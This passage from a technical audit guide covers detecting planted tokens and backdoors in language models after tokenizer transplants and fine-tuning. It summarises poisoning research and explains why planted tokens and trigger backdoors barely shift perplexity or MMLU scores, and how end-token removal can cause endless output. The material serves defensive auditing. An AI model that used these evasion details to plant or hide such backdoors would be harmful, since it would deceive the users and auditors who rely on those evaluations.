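The control can also show that a task is no longer useful. The small Llama model solves 1.4% of GSM8K problems after a clean transplant, so a tampered version could hardly do worse. The auditor should test for tampering on tasks where the control still scores well, which may mean dropping some that were useful for testing the original model.

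### Breaking the shift down

An average over a whole test set can hide where a shift comes from. Clean transplants degrade a model in recognisable places, so it helps to report results on numbers, languages and new tokens separately.

The auditor can start by comparing how the old and new tokenizers split numbers. *TokEval*, which doesn't require running a language model, measures how closely a tokenizer's splits match the usual grouping into thousands and whether it always splits numbers of the same length in the same way. It also runs sixteen basic checks, such as whether decoding a tokenized text returns the original. If the two tokenizers split numbers differently, the auditor should expect arithmetic performance to fall and should score items with and without calculations separately. If they split numbers in the same way, a collapse in arithmetic performance needs another explanation.

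Each language needs its own baseline. In one of Li and colleagues' transplants, perplexity rose about 8-fold in English and 48-fold in Mongolian. An average would hide that gap, and a delivered model tested on slightly more Mongolian than the control would look more damaged even if it weren't.

The third breakdown separates the tokens that the recipient already had from those it gained. The auditor can compare the losses of the control and the delivered model directly on each token. The original's tokens don't line up with the control's, so comparing those two models means adding up the losses over stretches of text that begin and end where both tokenizers make a cut. If badly built rows are the problem, the extra loss should be greatest on the new tokens and the text just after them. A planted token that takes 1% of the probability everywhere would add about 0.01 nats to every token. A small,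 even rise across ordinary words is therefore more suspicious than a larger one confined to the new vocabulary.

New tokens can also make a model produce ordinary words more often. Meister cites earlier work which found that giving a string its own token, rather than two, can raise its probability up to 17-fold. The models in that work were trained with their vocabularies, so the size of the effect may differ after a transplant. If the effect is even roughly similar, it is another reason for harmless words to rise in the ranking by sequence emission rate.

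Repeating the transplant with another method helps to separate the effect of the new vocabulary from that of the new embedding rows. *Efficient Low-Resource Language Models Using Tokenizer Transfer* (Gren and Kurfali, 2026) compares orthogonal matching pursuit with a simpler method, averaging the embeddings of each new token's pieces, across six languages and several kinds of fine-tuning, using a loss adjusted for bytes. An auditor could run the same comparison on a single model. A fault that appears with both methods probably comes from the new way of splitting text. A fault that appears only with the method that reads the donor's rows comes from those rows or from how the method uses them.

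### When the donor itself is the suspect

All of this assumes that the auditor has a trustworthy copy of the donor. Often the suspect file is the only copy, for example when an unknown user publishes a fine-tuned model with its own vocabulary and no earlier version exists. A control made from that file would also contain any planted row, so it wouldn't help.

As a possible substitute, the auditor can keep the delivered model's vocabulary but replace every row that came from the donor with an average of the recipient's rows, either all of them or only those for the pieces that make up the new token. This approach is inferred from how transplants work and is not an established audit method, but Goddard and Fernandes Neto's tests with average rows show roughly what to expect from models that have not been tampered with.

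| Recipient | Bits per byte, rebuilt rows | Bits per byte, average rows | MMLU, rebuilt rows | MMLU, average rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.716 | 0.718 | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.678 | 0.752 | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.742 | 0.899 | 62.2% | 59.4% |

When the two vocabularies overlap heavily, as in the first row, the neutralised model is almost as good as a real control for English text. With less overlap, it is noticeably worse than an honest transplant, because the new tokens all share the same average row and the model can't tell them apart. A delivered model should then beat its neutralised version on most tests, and the auditor should investigate any where it does worse. A small deficit doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. On GSM8K, the honest Qwen transplant solved 78.0% of the problems with rebuilt rows and 79.0% with average ones, a difference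 within the noise for a test of that size.

Comparison with the neutralised model could miss moderate damage, because that model sets a low standard. It is more useful for tracing a fault the auditor has already noticed. If an odd word keeps appearing in the delivered model's output and disappears when the new rows are neutralised, one or more of those rows is responsible. The auditor can restore half of the rows, see whether the word returns, and keep halving the group that causes it. With 57,000 new rows, this would isolate a single faulty row in about 16 rounds. The search would take longer if several rows contributed, and it would find an accidentally faulty row as readily as a planted one.

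Filling the rows with zeros would be quicker but riskier, because some models would then output mostly the new tokens, much as Hewitt's small GPT-2 did with "Aragorn". Neutralising also leaves the donor's tokenizer file in place, so the auditor has to check that file separately.

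## Whether a planted token shows up in perplexity and benchmark scores

An auditor can use a clean control to estimate how much of the damage to a model is normal. The remaining damage can reveal a planted token only if the token affects perplexity or benchmark scores. Liu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on whether it does.

The researchers measured each recipient in three states: as the original, after a clean transplant, and after the same transplant from a donor with a planted token (the compromised model). The main experiment used four tests on the 20 pairs of small models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters): perplexity per word on WikiText, plus LAMBADA, MMLU and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science questions). Separately, the researchers measured the planted token's sequence emission rate (SER) in written answers. Another 45 pairs included recipients with up to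 9 billion parameters and donors with up to 14 billion.

### Perplexity against each baseline

The counts below are not in the paper, but they follow from its figures for the 20 pairs.

Sixteen of the 20 clean transplants, which involved no tampering, raised perplexity by more than half compared with the original model. In the worst case, giving Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary to Qwen3-0.6B raised perplexity from 26 to 596.

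In 11 pairs, the compromised model produced the planted token in at least half of its answers on one of the three prompt sets. The table orders these pairs by how much higher the compromised model's perplexity was than the clean transplant's.

| Recipient | Donor | Original | Clean | Compromised | Rise over clean | Highest SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Ministral-3B | 18.02 | 43.02 | 734.85 | 1,608% | 100% |
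| Qwen3-0.6B | Ministral-3B | 26.16 | 107.04 | 446.54 | 317% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-2-2B | 29.06 | 35.35 | 50.24 | 42% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ministral-3B | 14.19 | 58.79 | 78.11 | 33% | 100% |
| Ministral-3B | Gemma-2-2B | 93.86 | 710.94 | 791.39 | 11% | 100% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Gemma-3-1B | 18.02 | 27.24 | 28.53 | 4.7% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Ministral-3B | 29.06 | 85.42 | 87.50 | 2.4% | 79% |
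| Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2-0.5B | 14.19 | 28.95 | 29.39 | 1.5% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-0.6B | 14.19 | 28.40 | 28.79 | 1.4% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Gemma-2-2B | 26.16 | 596.41 | 602.43 | 1.0% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | 29.06 | 46.11 | 46.46 | 0.8% | 70% |

A rule that rejects any model whose perplexity is more than 50% above the original's would reject all 11 compromised transplants, but also the clean versions of ten of them, so a rejection is little evidence of tampering. The only clean transplant that passes is Gemma-3-1B with Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary.

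A rule that rejects a perplexity rise of more than 10% over the clean transplant would catch five of the 11 pairs. Those five are exactly the pairs in which the token appeared in every answer on at least one prompt set. One of the six models it would miss put the token in 88% of its mathematics answers. The rule would also pass all nine pairs with weaker tokens. In one of those, Ministral-3B with Qwen2-0.5B's vocabulary, the token appeared in 39% of mathematics answers while perplexity rose by 0.2%.

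Lowering the limit to 0.5% would catch all 11 and still pass the nine weaker pairs. But this limit was derived from these same results, and it works only because the control is exact. An outside auditor may not know the transplant settings, and a different number of shared tokens per row can shift the score by far more than 0.5%, as it did in Mistral NeMo. The control comparison can therefore be very sensitive only if the auditor can reproduce the transplant almost perfectly.

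### Why perplexity moves so little

The transplant program builds each new row from the shared tokens alone, so adding a planted entry doesn't alter the other rows. The test text never contains the planted token, so the token can affect the score only by taking probability from other tokens. If it takes a share $p_i$ at position $i$, every other token's probability is multiplied by $1-p_i$, and the loss at that position rises by $-\ln(1-p_i)$.

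By this reasoning, perplexity can never fall. In one pair it fell from 42.04 to 42.02, which suggests numerical noise of around 0.05% in these measurements.

Suppose the token takes the same share $p$ everywhere. Write $R$ for the compromised model's per-token perplexity divided by the clean transplant's, and $T$ for the length of an answer in tokens. Then

$$R = \frac{1}{1-p}, \qquad \text{SER} = 1-(1-p)^T = 1-R^{-T} .$$

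Perplexity averages the planted token's effect over all positions, whereas SER rises if the token appears at any of them. With $T=256$, a small probability of emitting the token at each position can therefore produce a high SER while barely changing perplexity.

| Token's probability at each position | Rise in perplexity per token | Chance of at least one appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 2.5% |
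| 0.1% | 0.1% | 23% |
| 0.27% | 0.27% | 50% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 92% |
| 9.1% | 10% | over 99.99% |

When perplexity has risen by 10%, a typical answer contains the planted token about 23 times. This count assumes sampling with no cut-off. The measured rates can be lower because they come from sampling with a top-p of 0.9.

The formula roughly fits the last row of the table of pairs. A rise of 0.8% per word corresponds to a steady probability of about 0.6% per token, if words average 1.3 tokens. At that probability, the token would appear in about 77% of answers. The measured rates were 33% for general instructions, 47% for reading comprehension and 70% for mathematics.

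A planted token is easier to detect through perplexity if its probability varies widely between texts. For example, if a token has no effect on 99 texts out of 100 but takes 90% of the probability throughout the hundredth, perplexity over the whole collection rises by 2.3%, yet only 1% of answers contain the token. For a given rise in perplexity, a token with a steady probability appears in the most answers, provided that the test text resembles what the model writes. This makes auditing harder, because an attacker designs a planted token to be probable nearly everywhere.

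### When the model writes something unlike the test text

The caveat about test text matters a lot for some of the larger pairs. The table shows five of these pairs, chosen to illustrate the range. Each arrow points from the clean transplant to the compromised model.

| Recipient | Donor | Highest SER | Perplexity | LAMBADA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-0.6B | 66% | 11.21 → 11.21 | 75% → 75% | 65% → 65% |
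| Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-0.6B | 80% | 12.06 → 12.09 | 76% → 75% | 64% → 64% |
| Mistral 7B | Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 18.74 → 20.44 | 45% → 44% | 53% → 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Mistral 7B | 62% | 39.21 → 83.90 | 54% → 39% | 71% → 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Llama 3 8B | 100% | 27.21 → 61.12 | 64% → 44% | 70% → 70% |

In the first row, perplexity is the same to two decimal places. Allowing for rounding, a steady token that changed perplexity so little could appear in at most about 20% of answers. The planted token appeared in 12% of answers to general instructions, which is within that limit, but in 54% of mathematics answers and 66% of reading-comprehension answers. It must have been far more probable in those answers than in Wikipedia articles, and even a perfect control would not have revealed it on WikiText.

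In the fourth row, by contrast, perplexity more than doubled, but the token appeared in fewer than two thirds of answers on any prompt set. Similarly, in the main experiment, the planted row raised the perplexity of one donor, Gemma-3-1B, by 3%, but that donor produced the token in no more than 8% of its answers. A rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text is therefore a poor guide to how often users will see the token.

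An obvious improvement is to measure perplexity on the kind of text the model will write. The auditor can let the clean control answer the test prompts, then score each answer with both models. If $D$ is the delivered model's extra loss over a whole answer, $e^{-D}$ is the product of the shares $1-p_i$ that the planted token left to other tokens. Averaged over the control's answers, it gives the chance that the token never appears:

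$$\text{SER} = 1 - \operatorname{mean}\!\left(e^{-D}\right) .$$

The auditor doesn't need to know which entry is suspect, and one answer can reveal a small probability that sampling would usually miss. The formula holds for sampling at temperature 1 with no cut-off. The control has to match the delivered model in everything except the added entries. This method is inferred from the arithmetic above and is not an established way to audit a model.

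The attack's success was also uneven across the larger pairs. Among 23 pairs with a small recipient and a large donor, the median of the highest SER was 93%, though in one pair the token never appeared in the recipient. The highest SER averaged 65% over 16 pairs with a large recipient and a small donor, and 54% over six pairs of similar-sized larger models.

An auditor can't assume that an unusual recipient model is safe from a planted token. When Liu and colleagues transplanted a donor's vocabulary into Ministral-3B, a token designed for Gemma-2-2B appeared in up to 76% of answers. They also put five planted tokens, each aimed at a different recipient, into a single donor. The donor did not produce any of them, but each of the five recipients had at least one prompt set on which every answer contained a planted token.

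### Benchmarks that never let the model write

A planted token barely changes MMLU scores because the usual scoring program compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D at a single position and takes the highest as the model's answer. The token shrinks all four by the same factor, so their order stays the same however much probability it takes. Across the 20 small pairs, each compromised model's MMLU score was within about one percentage point of its clean transplant's.

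In the most striking case, Gemma-2-9B with Llama 3 8B's vocabulary produced the planted token in every answer on all three prompt sets, but its MMLU score was 70% with or without the token.

ARC-Challenge compares the probabilities of whole answers, adjusted for length. The planted token can take slightly different shares of probability from the tokens in each option, which can change the options' ranking. The effect was again small: across the 20 pairs, scores moved by at most two points, less than their standard error of four.

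LAMBADA is more sensitive because it has no list of options. The model gets an item right only if the correct last word ranks first in the whole vocabulary, so a planted token that ranks first makes the answer wrong. Qwen2-0.5B scored 41% after the clean transplant from Ministral-3B and 2% after the compromised one. But a token with a probability of 1% would rarely rank first, and in most pairs the LAMBADA score changed by a point or less.

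All four tests are teacher-forced, which limits how far these results apply to regression suites in general. Liu and colleagues used GSM8K prompts to count the planted token, but their benchmark results don't include how many problems the compromised models solved. A test that scores generated answers would probably show a larger effect, because a stray word can break a calculation or a required format. The instruction-following tasks in their recommended suite may therefore detect the token better than MMLU did. But a scorer that extracts only the final number would miss an insult in the middle of the working.

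Backdoors that activate only on a trigger leave benchmark scores unchanged for a different reason. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When a secret phrase comes first, a model with a working backdoor agrees with the wrong suggestion nearly every time. Without the phrase, a stealthy backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged at about 88%.

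Benchmark comparisons between a clean and a backdoored model can be too small to rule out a real loss in accuracy. In *BadEngram* (2026), the clean model answered 87 of 100 factual questions correctly and the backdoored one answered 84, which the paper attributes to sampling noise. That explanation is plausible, but the data are also consistent with a loss of up to about 13 points if the two results are treated as independent samples.

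*Winter Soldier* (2025) tested models of three sizes whose pretraining data had been altered to teach them a secret response to a secret prompt. Their scores on six benchmarks were within 2.4 points of those of clean models, some higher and some lower. The MMLU results are uninformative because every model scored between 23.9% and 25.9%, about what guessing would give. ARC-Easy and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, are better evidence because the models scored well above chance. No poisoned model scored more than 1.6 points below its clean counterpart on either test.

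### Transplants good enough to deploy

Someone could object that most of these compromised models would never reach users. If even the clean transplant ruins a model, an auditor who checks quality will reject it without having to find the token.

To test whether a planted token shows up in perplexity and benchmark scores, Liu and colleagues considered only clean transplants that stayed usable, meaning that perplexity was at most 1.25 times the original's and no benchmark score fell by more than two points. They applied this filter before checking whether the attack worked. In six of the pairs that passed, a planted token appeared in over 90% of the recipient's answers on at least one prompt set.

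| Recipient | Donor | Clean perplexity ÷ original | Highest SER in recipient | Highest SER in donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-2-2B | 1.216 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.002 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | 1.002 | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Ministral-3B | 1.003 | 97.7% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2-7B | 0.999 | 92.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-14B | 0.999 | 90.6% | 0% |

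These pairs show that the attack doesn't depend on a poor transplant, but the compromised models might still fail a regression suite, because the filter applies only to the clean versions. At least two of the six probably would. Mistral 7B's perplexity rose from 8.11 after the clean transplant to 9.26 with the planted token, and its LAMBADA score fell from 75% to 51%. Gemma-3-1B's LAMBADA score fell from 42% to 31%. In pairs like these, where a clean transplant changes little, the original model is nearly as good a baseline as a clean control.

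Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary is more worrying for an auditor who relies on benchmarks. It fails the perplexity filter, since even the clean transplant raised perplexity by 49%, but its benchmark scores held up well. The compromised model matched the original on LAMBADA, scored one point lower on MMLU, and scored three points lower on ARC-Challenge, which is within the noise. An auditor who checked only those three scores might well approve a model that put the planted token in two thirds of its reading-comprehension answers.

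Scoring the quality of generated text doesn't necessarily reveal a planted token. Liu and colleagues scored answers for coherence, and in one case the compromised model scored higher than the clean transplant. An occasional odd word may barely change the coherence score of a whole answer. The coherence results need some caution, because the SER reported with them for Ministral-3B with Qwen2-0.5B's vocabulary is 66%, while the highest SER in the main results is 39%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In the model that inserted an insult into worked arithmetic, perplexity was at most 0.5 above the clean transplant's.

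### What broad tests do catch

People who favour broad regression tests can reply that these tests find the most destructive outcome, a collapse of the model's output. Results from the five small models with the largest rises in perplexity support this. Four of them also lost between 11 and 39 points on LAMBADA compared with their clean transplants. The fifth, Ministral-3B, scored only 15% after the clean transplant and did not fall further. Liu and colleagues agree that severe damage tends to accompany a very active token, and they attribute the damage to the token displacing the model's normal output.

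This is a good reason to run the tests, but a high SER doesn't always mean a collapse. Mistral 7B with Gemma-2-9B's vocabulary produced the token in at least 98% of answers on every prompt set. Its perplexity was only 9% higher than the clean transplant's, and none of its three benchmark scores fell by more than a point. Counting tokens in the output is a more reliable test for hidden tags and occasional insults, which an attacker might prefer to a collapse.

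The experiments may also understate how hard a careful attacker's planted token would be to detect. Liu and colleagues did not try to keep the recipient's perplexity low, and a weaker token could still appear in many answers with less effect on perplexity and benchmark scores.

Most of the recipients were also small by current standards, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. To save computing time, the researchers used only 128 questions per subtask for MMLU and ARC-Challenge. That still gives a large total for MMLU, which has 57 subtasks, but ARC-Challenge has only one, and a five-point loss could easily go undetected with 128 questions. The researchers also did not test their proposed audit procedure on a mix of clean and compromised models, so their work doesn't show how many planted tokens it would find or how many clean transplants it would reject.

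## What repetition loops do and do not reveal

A planted token can repeat until it fills a whole answer, and Liu and colleagues list a systematic increase in repetition loops as one indicator of compromise. But models that haven't been tampered with also loop, so an auditor needs to know how often they do and why before interpreting a loop count.

### How a loop keeps going

Holtzman and colleagues brought wide attention to repetition loops in 2020. They showed that decoding methods which favour the most probable text tend to produce bland, repetitive writing, and noticed that each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely. Welleck and colleagues responded with a training method that lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used.

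In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, gave it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row, and tracked the probability of each token in the next copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further copies raised the probabilities more, until they levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, though the probabilities rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with.

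Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, trace the effect to attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In the model they examined, the first tokens and the most recent ones had most of the influence, so once the recent text is repetitive, the model predicts mainly from the repetition. When a loop began, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero.

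Low-temperature decoding then keeps the model in the loop. Suppose it is repeating a 20-token sentence and gives each token of the next copy a probability of 99%, with the other 1% on a single alternative. At temperature 1, it has an 82% chance ($0.99^{20}$) of finishing another copy, and on average it writes four or five more before leaving the loop. At temperature 0.5, the 99% becomes 99.99%, and the average rises to nearly 500 copies. Greedy decoding never leaves the loop, and neither does sampling with a top-p of 0.9, because it excludes the alternative. Sampling with a cut-off like this probably helps more by preventing loops than by ending them.

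### How often untampered models loop

Loops became less common as instruction-tuned models improved, but they returned with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures, and counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its answers and a related 32-billion-parameter model in 37%.

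In the same paper, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in only 4%. This result matters more for audits because it shows that training on another model's good answers can produce a model that loops much more than its teacher, with no attacker involved.

Pipis and colleagues attribute repetition loops to imperfect learning. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step with probability $1-p$ and restates something it has already written with probability $p$. If the student cannot distinguish the correct step from $n-1$ others, it gives each of these $n$ steps probability $(1-p)/n$, but restating is easy to learn, so it keeps its full probability $p$. With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the correct step gets 0.14 and restating gets 0.3, so greedy decoding keeps restating. Small models they trained to find paths through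 a graph behaved much like this.

The choice of prompts makes at least as much difference. Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems likely to cause loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logical paradoxes. The table compares loop rates on LoopBench with those on AIME and on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

| Model | AIME 2025 | SuperGPQA | LoopBench |
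|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 7.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, base version | 0% | 0.5% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

No published rate can therefore serve as the baseline. The auditor has to measure the rate for the original model and the clean control on the same prompts used for the delivered model.

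### Counting loops

The most common measure is the share of repeated n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens:

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-grams}} .$$

"The cat sat the cat sat the cat sat" contains seven three-word sequences. Four of them repeat an earlier one, so the repeated share is 57%. Tables and lists can score high on this measure without being loops.

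Measuring the longest repeated ending is a better way to find answers that got stuck in a loop. For each possible loop length $P$, a program counts backwards from the last token for as long as each token matches the one $P$ places before it. The longest match across all values of $P$ shows how much of the ending is a loop. This measure ignores a repeated table row in the middle of an answer, but it also misses loops in which a number goes up each time.

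Compressing the text catches those near-repeats. A general compression program such as gzip shrinks ordinary prose to roughly half its size and a long loop to a few percent. Longer texts compress better even without loops, so this works best when comparing answers of similar length.

The share of answers that reach the length limit is the easiest figure to get, because the software usually records why each answer ended. But it also includes long answers that don't loop. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) therefore counts a loop only if the answer reaches the limit and its wording keeps recurring, so an answer that repeats an equation and then ends normally doesn't count.

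Looser rules flag more answers as loops. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) flag an answer if a run of 20 tokens appears at least four times within 1,024 tokens. One of their models looped in 18.0% of its answers but reached the output limit in only 13.2%, so at least 4.8% of its answers looped and still finished.

All these measures need answers long enough to contain a loop. If the loop is $P$ tokens long, a run of $n$ tokens has appeared $k$ times only after

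$$(k-1)P + n$$

tokens. For a 40-token sentence, the rule of Pipis and colleagues needs 790 tokens. In an answer of only 256 tokens, it can detect loops of up to 11 tokens, while the rule of Alimaskina and colleagues detects loops of up to 78. Loops also tend to start late. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Right On Q*, found that repeated tokens made up 6.7% of the first 4,000 or so tokens of a damaged model's answers, but 21.1% of the text beyond 8,000.

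After a tokenizer transplant, the same token limit may allow more or less text than before, so it is safer to set the limit in characters and count repeated words.

A reasoning model may repeat the same ideas in different words before it starts repeating exact text. Duan and colleagues trained a monitor on models' internal states to detect this earlier phase. Across eight models, the monitor flagged 64% to 76% of loops before the exact repetition began, but it also flagged 24% to 34% of answers that never looped.

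Suppose the original model loops on 5 of 500 prompts and the delivered model loops on 20. If 3 prompts loop in both runs, then 17 loops are new and 2 have disappeared. The paired test used for regression suites gives a p-value of about 0.0004, so chance is a very poor explanation. The auditor now knows that the delivered model loops more, but the test doesn't identify the cause.

### Harmless causes

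A model ends an answer by producing a special end token, which the surrounding software has to recognise. A transplant can break either step. If the donor's end token is missing from the recipient's vocabulary, the transplant program builds its row from other tokens, and the model may then rarely produce it. The settings file may also still contain the old end token's number, which now belongs to a different token. In both cases the model keeps writing past the end of its answer and may start to repeat itself. Fine-tuning can cause the same fault, for example if a script cuts off long training examples before their end token.

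Similar setup faults occur in practice. Unsloth's *QwQ-32B*, a guide to running that model, describes users' complaints of endless output, repetition and trouble with the token that marks the model's reasoning. Unsloth offered corrected model files and separate instructions for some programs.

The wrong chat template probably has similar effects. A chat model learns to end its turn in conversations formatted with particular markers. If the template uses a different model's markers, the model may continue the conversation as if it were an ordinary document, which has no obvious place to stop.

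Quantization is the best-documented harmless cause. Zheng and colleagues found that the full-precision Qwen3-1.7B made no repetitive errors on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The 2-bit versions trained with three established methods made such errors on 11.4% to 54.0% of the problems, and the version trained with the researchers' own method did so on 2.4%.

Milder quantization seems much safer. In Alimaskina and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B in one 4-bit format completed its reasoning in every answer. But a user in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed* described endless repetition in several 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a newer Qwen model, including dozens of identical calls to the same tool. We can't tell from one complaint whether the quantization, the software or the model was at fault. If the delivered model is quantized, the auditor should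 quantize the original the same way before comparing them.

Greedy decoding can cause loops even in a model that works properly. In its documentation, Qwen tells users not to use greedy decoding with Qwen3's reasoning mode because it can lead to "endless repetitions", and recommends a temperature of 0.6. Auditors often like greedy decoding because its results are easier to reproduce.

This also weakens one part of the alarm policy from Liu and colleagues, who treat a collapse that persists under greedy decoding as a sign of compromise. If the collapse consists of loops, a sound model is also most likely to show it under greedy decoding. Loops that persist at the recommended temperature are more informative.

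Finally, a badly initialised row can fill an answer with one word, as "Aragorn" did in Hewitt's small GPT-2.

### Malicious causes

After Liu and colleagues gave SmolLM2 1.7B the vocabulary of Qwen2-0.5B, the model repeated a planted token through whole answers. An automatic coherence score fell from 0.999 for the original model to 0.624. A transplant without the planted token scored 0.778, so ordinary transplant damage accounted for nearly 60% of the fall.

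An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can use the training data to teach a model to produce endless output. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models (2024)* describes training examples that pair a secret trigger with an answer that lacks its end token. A model trained on them can write very long answers when the prompt contains the trigger, which ties up the computers that run it.

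It is hard to tell whether this fault is accidental or malicious, because a careless script can remove end tokens just as an attacker can. Repetitive training text is another possible cause, and it too can be accidental or deliberate. *Repetition In Repetition Out (2023)* argues that models learn to loop from repetitive patterns in their training data. In one of Pipis and colleagues' path-finding experiments, making one training example in 1,000 an endless loop was enough to push the probability of continuing a loop, once it had started, towards 1. A few repetitive documents might have the same effect on a language model.

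### Telling the causes apart

The end token and the chat template are the easiest things to check. The auditor can give the delivered model a finished answer written by the original model and measure the probability of the end token after the last word. If the probability is high, the model can stop, and the software is probably ignoring the token. If it is much lower than in the original model, the modification has damaged the model's ability to stop. Running this check with both the old and the new template shows whether the template is responsible.

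The next step is to correct any fault and run all 500 prompts again. Rerunning only the 20 that looped would be misleading, because with random sampling some loops disappear on a second try even if nothing has changed.

The auditor can then change the temperature to see whether the model can avoid the loop. This differs from the temperature test's use in the search for single tokens. The table shows what happened when Alimaskina and colleagues did this with two 2-bit models on MATH-500.

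| Model | Temperature | Answers that looped | Answers that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 18.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 94.6% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 90.2% | 93.4% |

Nobody had tampered with either model, yet the higher temperature removed more than a third of the larger model's loops and hardly any of the smaller one's. Duan and colleagues likewise found that loops of digits persisted at temperature 1. If loops disappear at a higher temperature, the decoding settings were at least partly responsible. If they persist, severe quantization, a bad row and a planted token all remain possible causes. Repeating the test without a top-p cut-off is worthwhile, because the cut-off can keep the model in a loop at any moderate temperature.

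Reading the looping answers often narrows the causes further. A model that repeats a sentence about the problem is probably stuck on the problem. Repeated digits may be correct, as in the decimal expansion of 1/7, which repeats 142857. If the model gives a complete answer and then repeats it, the end token is a likely cause, but quantization can have the same effect. Alimaskina and colleagues tried a program that stopped the model at the first loop and returned any answer it had already given, or reran the problem at full precision if there was none. This raised the 2-bit Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%.

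A single token unrelated to any of the prompts is much more suspicious, especially if it appears from the first word. Pipis and colleagues found that a model's predictions look fairly normal when an ordinary loop starts and become more confident as the text repeats. A strong planted token has a high probability without this build-up, so the auditor can check its probability just before it first appears. If that probability is already high across unrelated prompts, the token's row is probably at fault.

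A row that was bad by accident would give the same result, so the auditor still has to compare the row and its vocabulary entry with the donor's official release. A low first probability doesn't rule out a planted token either, because a weaker one could appear by chance and then sustain itself, as the random strings did in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

The clean control shows how many loops the modification normally causes. If a control looped on 17 of the 500 prompts in the earlier example, the transplant would account for most of the rise from 5 to 20, and the delivered model's three extra loops could easily be due to chance. If the control looped on only 6, about 14 loops would remain unexplained, and the auditor should start by reading the answers that looped only in the delivered model.

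### How much a loop count is worth

Loops have so many harmless causes that an increase alone is weak evidence of tampering. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers have tampered with 1% of delivered models, and that loops increase in half of those and in 30% of the rest. Finding an increase then raises the probability of tampering from 1% to only 1.7%. But if loops that remain unexplained after all the checks occur in 40% of tampered models and 2% of the others, finding them raises the probability to 17%. That justifies a closer look at the donor's files. A model that loops this much may also be unfit to deploy even if nobody tampered with it.

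With the first set of figures, finding no increase in loops lowers the chance of tampering only from 1% to 0.7%. Many planted tokens would not cause loops, because an attacker who wants to insert an insult or a hidden tag needs the rest of the answer to stay readable. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B's vocabulary to Ministral-3B, the planted token appeared in 96.5% of answers and made up 23.5% of the generated tokens. The coherence score was 0.83, compared with 0.93 for the clean transplant. A rule that flags long repeated passages could easily miss a token scattered through readable text. It would also miss a model trained to write endlessly in response to a secret trigger, unless a test prompt contained the trigger.

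## What the same tests can detect after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning normally leaves the vocabulary unchanged, so the auditor can use several measurements that don't work after a tokenizer transplant, such as comparing perplexity per token directly or subtracting one model's token scores from the other's. The results are harder to interpret, though, because training is meant to change the model, and the auditor has to work out which changes the training explains.

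In an invented example, training on medical text lowers a model's perplexity from 9.0 to 6.5 on medical articles and raises it from 12.0 to 13.0 on Wikipedia. Neither change is surprising. If the model also gave an unwanted token a probability of 1% at every position, its perplexity on Wikipedia would be 13.1 instead of 13.0. Nobody could notice the difference without knowing the exact perplexity of the same model without this fault.

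### Gains in one place, losses elsewhere

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Sixteen were popular models from Hugging Face, eight for mathematics and eight for programming. The researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals. The table shows average scores for each group.

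| Trained for | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 11.3% | 56.0% |
| Mathematics | IFEval (following instructions) | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench | 20.1% | 55.5% |
| Programming | IFEval | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| Programming | CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 95.9% | 62.2% |
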